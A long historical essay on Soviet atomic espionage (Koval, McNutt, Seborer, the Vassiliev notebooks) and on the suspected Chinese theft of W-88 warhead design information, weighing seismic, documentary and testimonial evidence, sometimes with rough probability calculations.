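George Koval was born in Iowa and moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932. The GRU sent him back to America as a spy in 1940, and the US Army drafted him three years later. The Army gave him technical training and posted him to Oak Ridge, then to a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that made polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction. He left the United States in 1948. The FBI investigated him in the 1950s but kept the investigation secret.

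Most people first heard of Koval in November 2007, when President Putin posthumously made him a Hero of the Russian Federation. The award is good evidence that Koval was a GRU agent, because American records show him working at the plants that the Russian government named. It is weaker evidence of how much his reports helped, because governments want the people they honor to look important.

### Vassiliev's notebooks and Russell McNutt

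In the early 1990s the SVR, the Russian foreign intelligence service that succeeded the KGB, agreed to help with a series of books by pairs of Russian and Western authors. Vassiliev, who had left the KGB in 1990 to become a journalist, worked with the American historian Allen Weinstein. Vassiliev read files on KGB operations in America from early 1994 to early 1996. The SVR did not let him photocopy anything, but he could write down as much as he liked, including whole passages word for word. Weinstein was supposed to see only summaries, with most real names left out, and a committee of senior SVR officers checked these first.

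Haynes and Klehr recount that the American publisher ran into financial trouble and cancelled the contract in 1995. The SVR no longer needed good publicity so urgently, and a Communist seemed likely to win the 1996 presidential election. After threats from Communist officers in the service, Vassiliev moved to London. He feared a search at the airport, so he took only his summaries, on computer disks, and left the notebooks with friends, who sent them to him by courier in 2001. Haynes and Klehr heard about the notebooks in 2005 and published a book with Vassiliev in 2009. All 1,115 pages of the notebooks are now open to the public.

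The notebooks identified the spy FOGEL as Russell McNutt, a civil engineer and a friend of Julius Rosenberg. *The Spectator* had linked FOGEL to Peierls. Other investigators had suggested the physicists Robert Oppenheimer and Philip Morrison, according to the History News Network's *John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr Say Rosenberg May Have Enlisted Two Spies*. From November 1943 McNutt worked for Kellex, a contractor for the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and Rosenberg put him in touch with the KGB the following February, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. On 25 February 1944 the KGB in New York told Moscow that FOGEL had supplied an assembly blueprint for one section of the plant. According to Pruitt, he later refused a transfer from New York to Oak Ridge, although the KGB pressed him to go. McNutt died in 2008, aged 93, a year before the book came out.

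The notebooks identify McNutt as the man who supplied the blueprints, but they leave some doubt about whether he knew their destination. In a plan of November 1944 that Vassiliev copied, KGB officers wrote that the agent had no great opportunities and "is used without his knowledge". A report from that February describes the same arrangement, with Rosenberg as the go-between. McNutt was a secret Communist, and he may have guessed where his friend Rosenberg was sending the blueprints.

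### Matching a covername to a person

Covernames are easiest to solve when an intelligence officer wrote them down next to the real names. Otherwise, researchers have to match personal details about the spy to records, as Lamphere did with the Venona telegrams.

The Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) shows how the two collections complement each other. They agree on the real names behind nearly 200 covernames. The notebooks identify more than 60 people whom the Venona analysts could not, and Venona identifies nearly 30 whom the notebooks do not. The notebooks also correct four of the analysts' identifications. Even with both collections, researchers have no real name for more than half of the covernames in the index.

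Covernames can also mislead. The KGB gave Rosenberg three, and it used "Smith" for four different people at different times. The Venona analysts at first thought that MAY, the acting head of the KGB's New York station (not Nunn May), was a diplomat called Pavel Fedosimov. In 1945, MAY disappeared from the New York telegrams and appeared in those from San Francisco, just as another diplomat, Stepan Apresyan, moved there. The analysts realised that MAY was Apresyan but left Fedosimov's name in most of their old footnotes, so a historian who relied on a single footnote could easily identify the wrong man.

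### Oscar Seborer

Identifying Oscar Seborer required matching Soviet and American records, because neither set was enough on its own. In a 1947 message that Vassiliev copied, Moscow told its officers in America to find a group of agents with whom it had lost contact. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) describes the message's contents. Three of the agents, "Relative", "Godfather" and "Godsend", were brothers. "Intermediary", who worked at Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, had organised the group. Godsend had been at Los Alamos and had supplied information about the bomb.

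Codebreakers had never read this message. Thousands of people left Los Alamos after the war, many of them for university, so the details about Godsend's career did not narrow the search much. In 2014, five years after the notebooks became public, the index still listed him as unidentified.

The FBI had the missing names in its own files. Since 1952 it had employed two senior American Communists, the brothers Jack and Morris Childs, as informants in an operation called SOLO. In November 1954 Jack Childs heard a Canadian Communist ask Isidore Needleman, a former lawyer for Amtorg, how to spell "Seborer". Needleman wanted news of two brothers who had gone to Moscow, and over the next year he asked Childs to help. He was reluctant to explain why, but told Childs a little more each time Childs said he could not make inquiries without knowing what they were about.

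In September 1955 Needleman told Childs that Oscar had been in New Mexico and that Childs knew what this meant. The FBI had hidden a microphone in Needleman's office, and the recording confirmed Childs's account of the conversation. Two months later Needleman wrote down the names of Oscar, his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife and her mother. Beside Oscar's name he noted that Oscar had given the Russians "the formula for the 'A' bomb". He burned the paper, then told Childs that he himself had been the intermediary between the brothers and a Russian.

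Other records show that Oscar had studied electrical engineering and that the Army sent him to Oak Ridge and then, in 1944, to Los Alamos, where he stayed until 1946. He was on a team that measured the ground shock from the first atomic test. In July 1951 he and the other three people on Needleman's list sailed for Europe, and the next year they vanished.

The FBI released the files in 2011, with the passages about Oscar's spying scattered over a few dozen of their tens of thousands of pages. Klehr and Haynes compared them with Moscow's message:

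| Detail in the KGB message | What other records show about Seborer | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Godsend worked at Los Alamos | Army technician there from 1944 to 1946 | Well, but so would thousands of others |
| He was one of three brothers in the group | Needleman named Oscar and Stuart as spies; a third brother, Max, was Needleman's assistant | Very well, though Max's role is an inference |
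| Intermediary worked at Amtorg | Needleman had been its lawyer and said he was the go-between | Very well |
| Moscow wanted Godsend to return to Los Alamos | Applied for a civilian job there in May 1947 and withdrew a month later | Well |
| Godsend was at the University of Chicago in 1947 | At the University of Michigan from September 1947 | Badly |

The last detail comes from the Wilson Center index. Klehr and Haynes say only that the KGB thought Godsend was at a university, and do not discuss the mismatch. Moscow had lost touch with Godsend and could have been wrong. Theodore Hall, whom Moscow mentioned in the same message, was studying at Chicago, so someone may have confused the two former Los Alamos men.

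A rough calculation suggests that the identification holds despite the wrong university. Suppose there was a 1 in 50 chance that Moscow would place Seborer at Chicago by mistake, and that 1 in 10 of the other candidates were actually there. The likelihood ratio is then 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 0.2, so the mismatch cuts the odds that Godsend was Seborer to a fifth of what they were. But very few people at Los Alamos can have had both a brother in the same spy ring and a go-between from Amtorg. Even if as many as 1 in 1,000 of the others fitted that description by chance, Seborer's match would raise the odds about a thousandfold. Taken together, the match and the mismatch would still raise them about 200-fold.

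The evidence is much weaker on what Seborer gave away. Needleman was trying to persuade Childs to help, so he had a reason to exaggerate when he used the word "formula", which suggests the whole bomb. Moscow wrote in 1947 that the group "had hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer may have supplied more before the KGB took over the group in 1945, perhaps from the GRU. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of a GRU officer, Arthur Adams, and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Seborer was working there at the time, but the two historians acknowledge that Koval could equally have supplied the notes. Their conclusion that Seborer provided something is the safest one. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* still describes Fuchs's information as almost certainly the most useful that the Soviet Union received from the laboratory.

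Needleman's remarks in September 1955 are probably the first sound evidence of Seborer's spying, so detection took 10 to 12 years, depending on when he started. The FBI had investigated both brothers' loyalty before they left and found Communist connections but no sign of espionage. The FBI's leaders were reassured in an internal memo that the Bureau was "not vulnerable" to criticism for the delay.

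The FBI showed photographs of the brothers to four confessed spies: David and Ruth Greenglass, Harry Gold, and Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier who had defected to the FBI in 1945. None of them recognised either man. Seborer belonged to a separate network, so the series of confessions that began with Fuchs did not lead investigators to him.

The FBI also had to be careful about whom it questioned. If Needleman learned that agents were asking about the Seborers, he might realise that Childs had talked, and the FBI would lose its best source inside the Communist Party. A niece of Stuart's mother-in-law had written to the State Department in 1952, worried about her missing aunt, and agents eventually presented their interviews as a response to her letter. Needleman heard about the interviews and apparently believed the story. SOLO continued until 1980. Seborer died in Moscow in 2015, four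 years before Klehr and Haynes named him as a spy.

### Whether the notes can be trusted

All these identifications except Nunn May's and Koval's depend partly on copies. A copyist can misread a name, leave out a qualification or invent an entire document. Mitrokhin brought out typed versions of his own notes and some envelopes of handwritten ones, not the six trunks of KGB files that newspapers reported. Nobody outside Russia can compare his notes or Vassiliev's notebooks with the originals.

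Haynes and Klehr accept that Vassiliev made small mistakes, such as forgetting to mark the end of a quotation, and that he could not always remember what his abbreviated notes meant. But they argue that the notebooks are genuine, because they contain the full text of telegrams that American codebreakers had only partly read, and because the people they name fit the details in the decrypted parts. Their further claim that no forger could have invented some of the details is less convincing. A good novelist could have made up Moscow's complaint in July 1944, for example, that whoever was typing up FOGEL's material in New York barely understood English.

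Comparing Vassiliev's notes with independent records is a better test. He copied a report of 16 November 1944 that Fuchs had telephoned his sister from Chicago, which matches the decrypted telegram of that date. He dates the first report on Hall to 11 November, while the decrypted telegram is dated 12 November, a small discrepancy one would expect in real notes. A sceptic could reply that Vassiliev could have copied from the first Venona translations, which came out while he was still working in the archive.

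That objection fails in Seborer's case. Vassiliev made his notes by 1996 and they became public in 2009, two years before the FBI released the files about Needleman. A forger would have had to invent a group of brothers with a Los Alamos spy and a go-between at Amtorg, and happen to match a secret FBI investigation. This is very strong evidence that Vassiliev was copying real KGB papers.

Even an accurate copy can repeat an officer's mistake or exaggeration. Haynes and Klehr acknowledge this and look for other sources that agree. They still prefer messages that KGB officers wrote to one another at the time to stories that officers told later. Several retired officers published memoirs in the early 1990s about an atomic spy called "Perseus". Haynes and Klehr believe that Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, whose spying was not yet public. Denials in memoirs can also be unreliable.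 Alger Hiss was an American diplomat accused of spying for Moscow. *Interpreting Russian Files*, an essay on a website that defends him, cites the retired KGB general Vitaly Pavlov, who called the accusation "pure fabrication" in 1996. Pavlov was writing for the public about the service where he had spent his career, so his denial carries little weight without documents.

Mitrokhin's notes are harder to check than Vassiliev's because by 2008 MI6 and his family had released only a small part of them, and nothing about operations in the United States. But Western services could investigate the people he named. Straw told Parliament that the material had closed many unsolved cases, confirmed earlier suspicions and cleared some people's names, according to Hansard. Forged notes would probably not have produced such results in many countries, although outsiders cannot check the government's account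 of them.

The SVR also limited what Vassiliev's notebooks could contain by choosing which files he could read. Its censors did not remove names from the notebooks, because they reviewed only his summaries. But he saw only some of the personal files on agents and only the first volume of the KGB's file on the Manhattan Project, and that volume stops at the end of 1945. A person's absence from the notebooks is therefore weak evidence of innocence, especially if that person worked for the GRU, whose files he did not see.

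### Waiting for Moscow

Britain and the United States had little control over when this evidence arrived. Gouzenko defected because his superiors were calling him home. Mitrokhin could copy so much because the KGB put him in charge of moving its foreign intelligence archive to a new building. He could bring his notes out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Vassiliev had about two years in the archive before the project lost political support in Russia. Koval's name became widely known when the Kremlin celebrated him.

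Western officials could control how they received people who came to them. Canadian officials nearly sent Gouzenko back to his embassy, and the CIA let Mitrokhin go to a different service. Officials have good reasons to doubt a stranger with a bag of copied secrets, but the effort of examining the papers is small compared with the harm of losing them.

No one can tell how many atomic spies are still unknown. Needleman told Childs that the Soviet Union had run "dozens of apparatuses" in wartime America. He may have been boasting, and the KGB and GRU files that could settle the question remain closed in Moscow.

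## China's nuclear tests and the suspicion that the W-88 design was stolen

A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, so a government can study a rival's tests even without a spy or defector inside the rival's weapons programme. The United States first did this with the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists exploded their first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, by coincidence the same day the FBI received the report that identified Fuchs. Five days later, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska caught radioactive dust on its filters.

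### What the dust showed in 1949

Many of the lighter nuclei that fission produces are radioactive and decay at known rates. Chemists could work out when the fissions had happened by comparing how much of each was left. The dates agreed, which pointed to a single burst and ruled out a reactor that had been running for months. The dust also contained plutonium, the bomb's fuel. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

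The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely year for a Soviet bomb. An analyst who took the earlier test as a sign of espionage would have been right, because the Soviets had used information from Fuchs to build a close copy of Fat Man. But the dust from the test could not show this, since a plutonium bomb of purely Soviet design would have left much the same residue. Soviet physicists already had such a design, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy, and they tested it in 1951. The evidence of copying came from decrypted telegrams and from Fuchs himself.

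When China tested its first bomb in 1964, American analysts expected to find plutonium in the debris but found only uranium. After October 1980, China tested only underground, where the rock traps nearly all the debris, so the most direct evidence of what had exploded was the seismic signal.

### From a tremor to a yield

Seismologists measure the tremor's magnitude and use a formula to estimate the yield in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). For hard rock in a geologically stable region, such as the former Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, a standard version is:

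magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield)

The Independent reported a magnitude of 5.6 for a Chinese test, evidently the one on 17 August 1995. That gives:

log10(yield) = (5.6 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 1.53

yield = about 34 kilotons

The two constants depend on the ground. Hot rock deep under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the shock, so seismologists have used 3.92 and 0.81 there. With those constants, the same tremor would give a yield of about 119 kilotons. China's test site, Lop Nur, has waterlogged granite, so the Kazakh constants suit it much better, though they still come from a different site. American and Soviet scientists checked their formulas in 1988 by measuring explosions at each other's sites, but China had no such arrangement.

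Even with the right constants, an error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the yield by a factor of almost two. The Wisconsin Project (1999), a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, lists the August 1995 test at 20 to 80 kilotons.

A state can also muffle a test by detonating it in a large cavity. American officials alleged in February 2026 that China had done this in June 2020. According to *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (Schneider, 2026), they put the yield at about 10 tons if there was no cavity and said that a cavity could hide a yield 20 to 40 times as large, or more. The Kazakh formula gives only about 5 tons for the tremor's magnitude of 2.75, so the formula is probably less reliable for very small explosions.

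None of this shows how much the device weighed. A 34-kiloton explosion could come from a bomb as heavy as Fat Man, at more than four tons, or from a hundred-kilogram warhead. Designers can also test a warhead at reduced power, for example by leaving out some of the uranium in the secondary, so the test yield may be lower than the weapon's full yield.

### The neutron bomb and "Tiger Trap"

China was already suspected of stealing data on an earlier American warhead, the W-70, which armed the short-range Lance missile. One version of the W-70 was a neutron bomb, which releases more of its energy as neutrons and less as blast and heat. According to the Congressional Research Service, press reports in 1990 said that China had stolen the data from Lawrence Livermore, the California weapons laboratory, in the late 1970s or early 1980s. The FBI called its investigation "Tiger Trap". The laboratory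 dismissed the suspected scientist after two years, but the FBI never had enough evidence to bring charges.

It is unclear when the investigation began. The Congressional Research Service suggests 1986, which is hard to reconcile with the Cox committee's statement that the government learned of the theft within months. Either way, the suspicion came before China's 1988 neutron bomb test, so the test did not expose the theft.

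Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, reports that China's neutron bombs of the 1980s had yields of one to two kilotons but shook the ground only as much as an explosion of 300 to 500 tons would, because so much of their energy escaped as neutrons. An analyst with only seismic data would have seen a very small explosion and could not have told what kind of weapon caused it.

Chinese sources describe a long development. According to a 2015 history from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, Chinese designers combined their work on the neutron bomb with their work on smaller warheads because the two shared principles. They conducted five tests for both purposes between 1982 and 1984, and regarded the last, on 19 December 1984, as the breakthrough. If they had the W-70 design by then, they still needed the tests. The Congressional Research Service also mentions reports that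 China sought more American neutron bomb data in 1995, perhaps because the 1988 test had failed.

This history gives reasons both to suspect and to doubt that China stole the W-88 design. If China had probably stolen one American design, it was more likely to have stolen another. But Chinese designers were testing ideas for small warheads by 1982, before the Energy Department thought the W-88 information had leaked, between 1984 and 1988.

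### The tests of 1992 to 1995

On 21 May 1992 China set off its largest underground explosion. The press widely reported a yield of one megaton, while the Wisconsin Project cites a respected estimate of 660 kilotons. By the Kazakh formula, these yields differ by only 0.14 in seismic magnitude. China carried out more tests over the next four years, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* (1999), American intelligence agencies thought these showed that it was working on lighter thermonuclear warheads with more explosive power for their weight.

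China had reason to finish its new warheads quickly, because governments were negotiating a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, and a country that had not finished before the ban might never be able to. Declassified reports collected in *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000* (Richelson, 2006) show that the CIA had made this connection by February 1993. A joint study by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency in September 1994 was titled "Racing Against a Comprehensive Test Ban". China was also developing the DF-31, a mobile missile that needed a smaller warhead than the old missiles in silos.

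American agencies knew much less about what each test was for. In November 1995 the CIA offered three explanations for what it thought was probably a nuclear test that September.

Even a visit to China's main weapons laboratory revealed little about its testing. Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, was visiting the laboratory in Mianyang in October 1994 when its scientists held a test at Lop Nur. Hecker recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that he had no idea the test was happening. His hosts had told him that they wanted a few more tests to make their weapons safer, but according to Zhang, the October test demonstrated key principles for a second generation of warheads.

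*The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (Zhang 2025) is the fullest account of these tests. Zhang argues that China exploded two devices at the same moment on 8 June 1996, and Hecker finds this convincing. If Zhang is right, China conducted 46 tests, rather than the 45 that outsiders had counted for almost thirty years.

### The analysts' argument

In spring 1995 a small group of analysts working for Notra Trulock, the Energy Department's intelligence chief, concluded that China had used stolen American design information. They set out their view in memoranda in April and May. The government has not released the full reasoning, but from later public accounts it seems to have run roughly like this:

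1. The tests showed that China was developing much smaller and lighter warheads.
2. The new warheads resembled the W-88.
3. Chinese designers were a generation behind and could not have caught up so quickly by themselves.
4. They must therefore have had American secrets.

The analysts were right that the warheads were getting smaller. Zhang describes the "535", which weighed 210 kilograms and yielded 425 kilotons, and the "5×5", which weighed 95 kilograms and yielded 95 kilotons. Schneider points out that an earlier outside estimate had put Chinese warheads of about 1990 at 500 kilograms, so even well-informed observers had overestimated the weight by a factor of two or more.

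China would have wanted smaller warheads for its new missiles whether or not it had stolen anything, so its interest in them is very weak evidence of theft.

### How much the warheads resembled the W-88

Seismic signals from a nuclear test do not reveal the warhead's shape, so any evidence that China's design resembled the W-88 had to come from other sources. An American official said in *Anemic Arsenal Clouds China's Nuclear Threat* (Los Angeles Times, May 1999) that China had correctly identified one of the methods for fitting a primary into a small space and had tested its own version between 1992 and 1995. The official added that it was very hard to distinguish what China had learned from the United States and what it had learned elsewhere or worked out for itself.

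Any resemblance could also have come from the shared problem of fitting a warhead into a narrow missile nose. *Cox Report*, an online encyclopedia entry on the committee's findings, quotes Hu Side, who directed the Mianyang laboratory, as saying that the shape of China's new primaries was "the only logical way to reduce the diameter". Hu had a strong motive to deny theft, but his point about geometry can be assessed without trusting him.

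Zhang rates the 535 at about 80 per cent of the W-88's efficiency and largely denies that espionage helped much. Schneider, looking at the same numbers, thinks the 535 could be a Chinese version of the W-88, at least in its secondary. The shape of the primary favours Zhang's view, because the 535's was round, while public accounts describe the W-88's as egg-shaped. China's oval primary came with the 5×5, a much less powerful warhead. The difference in shape makes a straight copy less likely, though a designer could still have taken one idea from the W-88 and left another.

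### Whether China could have done it alone

The argument that China stole the W-88 design rested mostly on the belief that China could not have developed such a warhead on its own. Risen and Gerth (1999) reported this belief to the public in *China Stole Nuclear Secrets From Los Alamos, U.S. Officials Say*, writing that China had been a generation behind until recently and then made a leap.

A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent suspicion of theft, and thinks that a China with stolen designs would have had a 90 per cent chance of producing tests like these. Without theft, the chance is 80 per cent if Chinese designers are good enough and 5 per cent if they are not. The result then turns on how good the analyst thinks they are:

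| Analyst's confidence that China was able enough | Chance of the tests without theft | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion of theft afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 18 | 82% |
| Even odds | 42.5% | 2.1 | 35% |
| Certain | 80% | 1.1 | 22% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. An analyst who is sure that a rival is incapable will attribute every success to theft and never consider that the rival is better than the analyst thought.

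China's record gave good grounds for considering that it had developed the design itself. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, notes that China went from its first atomic bomb test to its first hydrogen bomb test in two years and two months, faster than any of the other four original nuclear powers. Some American specialists suspect that foreign intelligence helped with that too, so the speed isn't perfect proof of native skill, but it gave little reason to assume that the Chinese were slow.

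American analysts could detect China's nuclear tests but not the years of calculation between them. With that work taken into account, the leap of the 1990s also looks less sudden. The campaign to build a second generation of warheads began in the late 1970s, according to the Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026). Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist, heard a similar account when he visited China's weapons laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, Chinese scientists said that they had worked on small warheads since the 1970s, had failed for lack of supercomputers, and had succeeded with a test on 25 September 1992. In 1990 their only machine that could run the necessary two-dimensional calculations was in a factory 1,300 kilometres from Beijing, and designers had to travel there to use it.

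Zhang relies on what Chinese weapons scientists have published over the past three decades. These scientists are unlikely to write that they stole a design, so their silence about espionage is very weak evidence that none took place. Their accounts of dates and the purposes of tests are more useful, particularly where they show work on small warheads before the W-88 information could have leaked.

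### Other places the knowledge could have come from

Even if China had help, it need not have come from a spy in an American laboratory. Garwin notes that public information about the W-88 included its yield of about 500 kilotons and its conical casing, less than six feet tall and 22 inches across the base. Even these figures are a valuable hint to an experienced designer about what is achievable. Garwin adds that open research on astrophysics and fusion, which Chinese designers could use, had greatly improved the methods for calculating such explosions.

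Russia is another possible source of help. Hecker found that Chinese and Russian weapons institutes began working together in 1992, and that Russian specialists went to Mianyang in May 1993 to calibrate pressure sensors of a kind useful in weapons research. Some people also speculated that Russia or France had given China test data. Russian help might have contributed to the later tests, but it probably came too late to explain those of 1992.

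China could also have combined theft with its own work, using a few stolen facts about the W-88 to choose between designs its scientists had already drawn up. Hecker thinks something like this is likely, and says nobody can tell from public information how much the stolen facts helped. He ran Los Alamos during the years in question and has an interest in the answer, but Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who criticised the Cox report in 1999, also saw no way to separate the contributions of espionage, published knowledge and China's own work.

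The analysts may well have been right that China had stolen something, but the tests were weak evidence of theft. Trulock brought in a panel of weapon designers that summer, and they accepted that China might have made its advances on its own. The first sound evidence of a W-88 leak was the document the walk-in provided.

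## The 1995 walk-in document and what the weapon designers concluded

The walk-in approached the CIA outside China in 1995 and handed over an official Chinese document marked "Secret". The Los Angeles Times (2000) described the walk-in as a Chinese official. According to the Congressional Research Service, Representative Cox said the walk-in had also offered material to Taiwan. Trulock's analysts had already written their memoranda on Chinese espionage when the document arrived. American weapon designers were studying the document by mid-August.

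The CIA faxed the document to the Energy Department but at first did not give the FBI a copy. *The Predicate* notes that this delay may have broken a law requiring agencies to tell the FBI immediately when they learn of a leak to a foreign power.

*China Spy Probe Shifts to Missiles* (Pincus and Loeb, 2000) reported that the CIA had received 13,000 pages of secret Chinese papers, which government linguists took four years to translate fully. The intelligence agencies concluded only after the translation that Chinese spies had collected more American missile technology than nuclear secrets. A senior law enforcement official called the delay a major blunder.

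### What the document contained

The document was dated 1988. *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* reports that the document contained design information on the W-88 and technical information on five other American warheads, and that it treated American warheads as the standard against which China should measure its own. The Los Angeles Times reported that the document gave the exact width of the W-88's primary at its narrowest point and disclosed that the primary was not a sphere.

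These details were much stronger evidence than the nuclear tests, because China could not have got them from its own research. American engineers had chosen the width of the W-88's primary, and nobody could calculate it from the laws of physics. The minutes of the designers' August meeting record their view that the information could not have come from unclassified sources. Investigators later noticed a copied error in the capsule length, which also suggested that the details were not China's own work.

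The document showed that China knew certain facts about the W-88, but not that Chinese designers had used them in the warheads they tested from 1992.

### A source under Chinese control

The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had directed the walk-in. On 29 July 1996 it formally alerted the agencies that had received the document, and the FBI suspended its investigation. Three weeks later, Energy Department officials told the FBI they stood by their original conclusion, and the investigation resumed.

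The Congressional Research Service lists several proposed explanations for why the walk-in handed over a document showing that China had stolen secrets about a warhead. Chinese intelligence may have wanted the CIA to trust the walk-in, perhaps so that it would believe false information later. It may have wanted to deter the United States from intervening in a regional crisis by making China's nuclear weapons look more formidable. It may have hoped to set off a disruptive spy hunt, or to bring Chinese students home by making Americans suspicious of them. The handover could also have been a blunder. Other explanations do not involve Chinese intelligence. The walk-in may have been selling papers for personal gain, or a rival of China may have planted them in Taiwan.

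*The Predicate* mentions one more possibility, that China wanted to learn from the American reaction whether particular information in the document was correct. If China had stolen the information, it may not have known whether to trust it, and American alarm would have helped to confirm it. No public evidence favours any of these motives over the others.

The motive for supplying the document matters less than one might expect to the question of whether China had American secrets. Whoever wrote it knew the width of a secret component, which a forger would be very unlikely to guess correctly. If a rival of China forged the document, the accurate details would show only that the rival had American secrets, but if Chinese intelligence supplied it, China had them. The CIA's judgement about the walk-in therefore strengthens the case that W-88 information had reached China.

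The document is weaker evidence of how much China had if Chinese intelligence chose its contents. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that China had the whole W-88 design or only a few facts about it, and finds no blueprints among the papers. If China had the whole design and a disloyal official had grabbed whatever was within reach, there might be a 40 per cent chance that the papers included some blueprints. Their absence would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.6, and would lower the probability that China had the whole design from 50 per cent to about 38. But if Chinese intelligence had chosen the papers and wanted to hide how much it knew, it would have left any blueprints out. The ratio would be close to 1, and the analyst would have learned almost nothing. If it had wanted to impress the Americans instead, it could have put every secret it had into the document, so that readers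 would mistake a small collection for a sample of a large one.

A controlled source can also mislead investigators about when a theft happened, because a false date is much easier to supply than a correct secret measurement. The document's 1988 date is therefore weaker evidence than its technical details.

The choice of what to include in a document can also steer an investigation, intentionally or not. Thompson and Lieberman found that the Energy Department investigated only the W-88, although the information it had in 1995 pointed to the possible loss of secrets about several warheads. According to the Cox committee, neither the department nor the FBI had begun to investigate the loss of information on the other five warheads by January 1999. The FBI also did not try to question the walk-in for more leads before 1999, apparently because of the CIA's warning.

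### Designers and analysts

The American inquiry into whether China had obtained W-88 design information was called Kindred Spirit. In July 1995 Trulock's office assembled a panel of about fifteen people, the Kindred Spirit Analytical Group, to check his analysts' conclusions. The panel's members came from the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia), the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Trulock's office.

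The group met four times in Washington. At the first meeting, on 10 July, Trulock asked whether the group could rule out espionage as a probable source of China's progress, and the members realised they needed more weapon designers to answer him. A scientist from the weapons design division at Los Alamos chaired the other three meetings. By the second meeting, on 26 July, the group was moving away from the analysts' view, and a dissenter later had a footnote added to the agreed minutes. The members discussed the walk-in document on 16 August and met for the last time on 7 September.

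The analysts knew the intelligence reports, while the scientists had designed and tested dozens of warheads. One participant called the two camps "voting members and tire kickers". The tire kickers were intelligence staff who sat away from the table and never spoke. The analysts' advantage disappeared as the scientists read the same reports. In the end, only one member still held the most sweeping view of what China had taken.

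One participant believed that the group would never have agreed without the walk-in document. The tests alone had evidently not persuaded these experts that China had stolen anything. At a briefing the next year, Deputy Energy Secretary Charles Curtis heard that the department would not have known of the loss without the document. One official found the document convincing enough to recommend ending the scientists' work.

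### The nine points of 8 September

The group set out its conclusions in nine bullet points, dated 8 September 1995. Its members later recalled long arguments over individual words. Only one member dissented, from two of the points. The group planned a full report but never wrote one. One member drafted a six-page explanation, with his own comments in italics to separate them from the agreed text, but it never circulated. The group met again in May 1996 to brief Curtis and decided that its nine points were still accurate.

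The public cannot read the points because government censors removed them from *The Predicate*, along with the passages that define exactly what China had obtained. One question at the start of the chapter is "Did KSAG assess" (KSAG is the group's initials), followed by a deletion. A slide, apparently from the briefing for Curtis, says the loss of something was of "material assistance" to China, but the censors deleted what was lost.

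The rest of the chapter makes it fairly clear that the group found China had obtained some classified information on the W-88. The loss was limited, and the review team wrote that the broader theft the FBI spent years investigating "was never established to have occurred". The information had helped China by showing its designers what was achievable and which unproductive approaches to avoid. But the group also concluded that China might have made the advances seen in its weapons programme on its own.

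These findings are consistent with one another, because a few stolen facts can guide designers who still do most of the work themselves.

An FBI cable of October 1995 reports second-hand that the group thought China could possibly have come up with the information without help, but probably had not. This sounds less favourable to China than the conclusion in *The Predicate*, but that conclusion was about the progress of the weapons programme, not the information. The cable is also weak evidence, because the account passed through at least two people before reaching the agent who wrote it down.

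The analysts complained that the scientists had identified possibilities and ignored probabilities. They had a point, since showing that China could have developed its warheads alone does not show how likely it was to have done so. But estimating that probability requires knowing how hard such a warhead is to design, and the designers knew this much better than the analysts did. After the designers went home, the analysts returned to their original view, and Energy Department officials presented it to the FBI as though it were the group's.

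The group's one apparent mistake was to put the earliest possible date of the theft at 1984. Later reviewers found older documents that already contained the lost information, so the theft may have happened before then. In that case, detection took longer than the seven to eleven years that the department's dates imply.

### The Cox committee's stronger claims

The House set up the Cox committee in June 1998 to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, the committee turned to nuclear secrets only after Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, drew its attention to the problem on 15 October. It heard testimony on the subject on two days and approved its report on 30 December. A declassified version came out the following May.

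The committee concluded that the walk-in's information had "definitely confirmed" the suspicions raised by China's tests. It said China had stolen classified information on seven warheads, including the W-88 and the older W-70, and that stolen secrets had given China design information "on a par with our own". It also said China had carried out too few tests, compared with the United States, to have developed advanced warheads on its own.

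The walk-in document confirmed that China had W-88 information, but it did not confirm the suspicion that China had used such information to build the warheads it was testing.

The argument from the number of tests is also weak. The American total covers decades of work on many weapons, so it is a poor guide to how many tests a country needs to develop one or two small warheads. The designers in the Kindred Spirit group had far more experience of testing than the committee, and they had not ruled out that China succeeded alone. The committee acknowledged in its own chapter that the skill of China's designers was unclear, which is hard to reconcile with certainty about what they could not have done.

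John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, published his objections through the Arms Control Association. He thought the record on the W-88 was thin because the committee had relied on a few witnesses and had not checked their testimony with weapons experts at the laboratories. He said the intelligence agencies had estimated that China obtained classified facts about four of the other warheads, such as their weight relative to their yield, but no design information. He also doubted that China had a full set of W-88 blueprints, which would have been voluminous because the weapon has several thousand parts.

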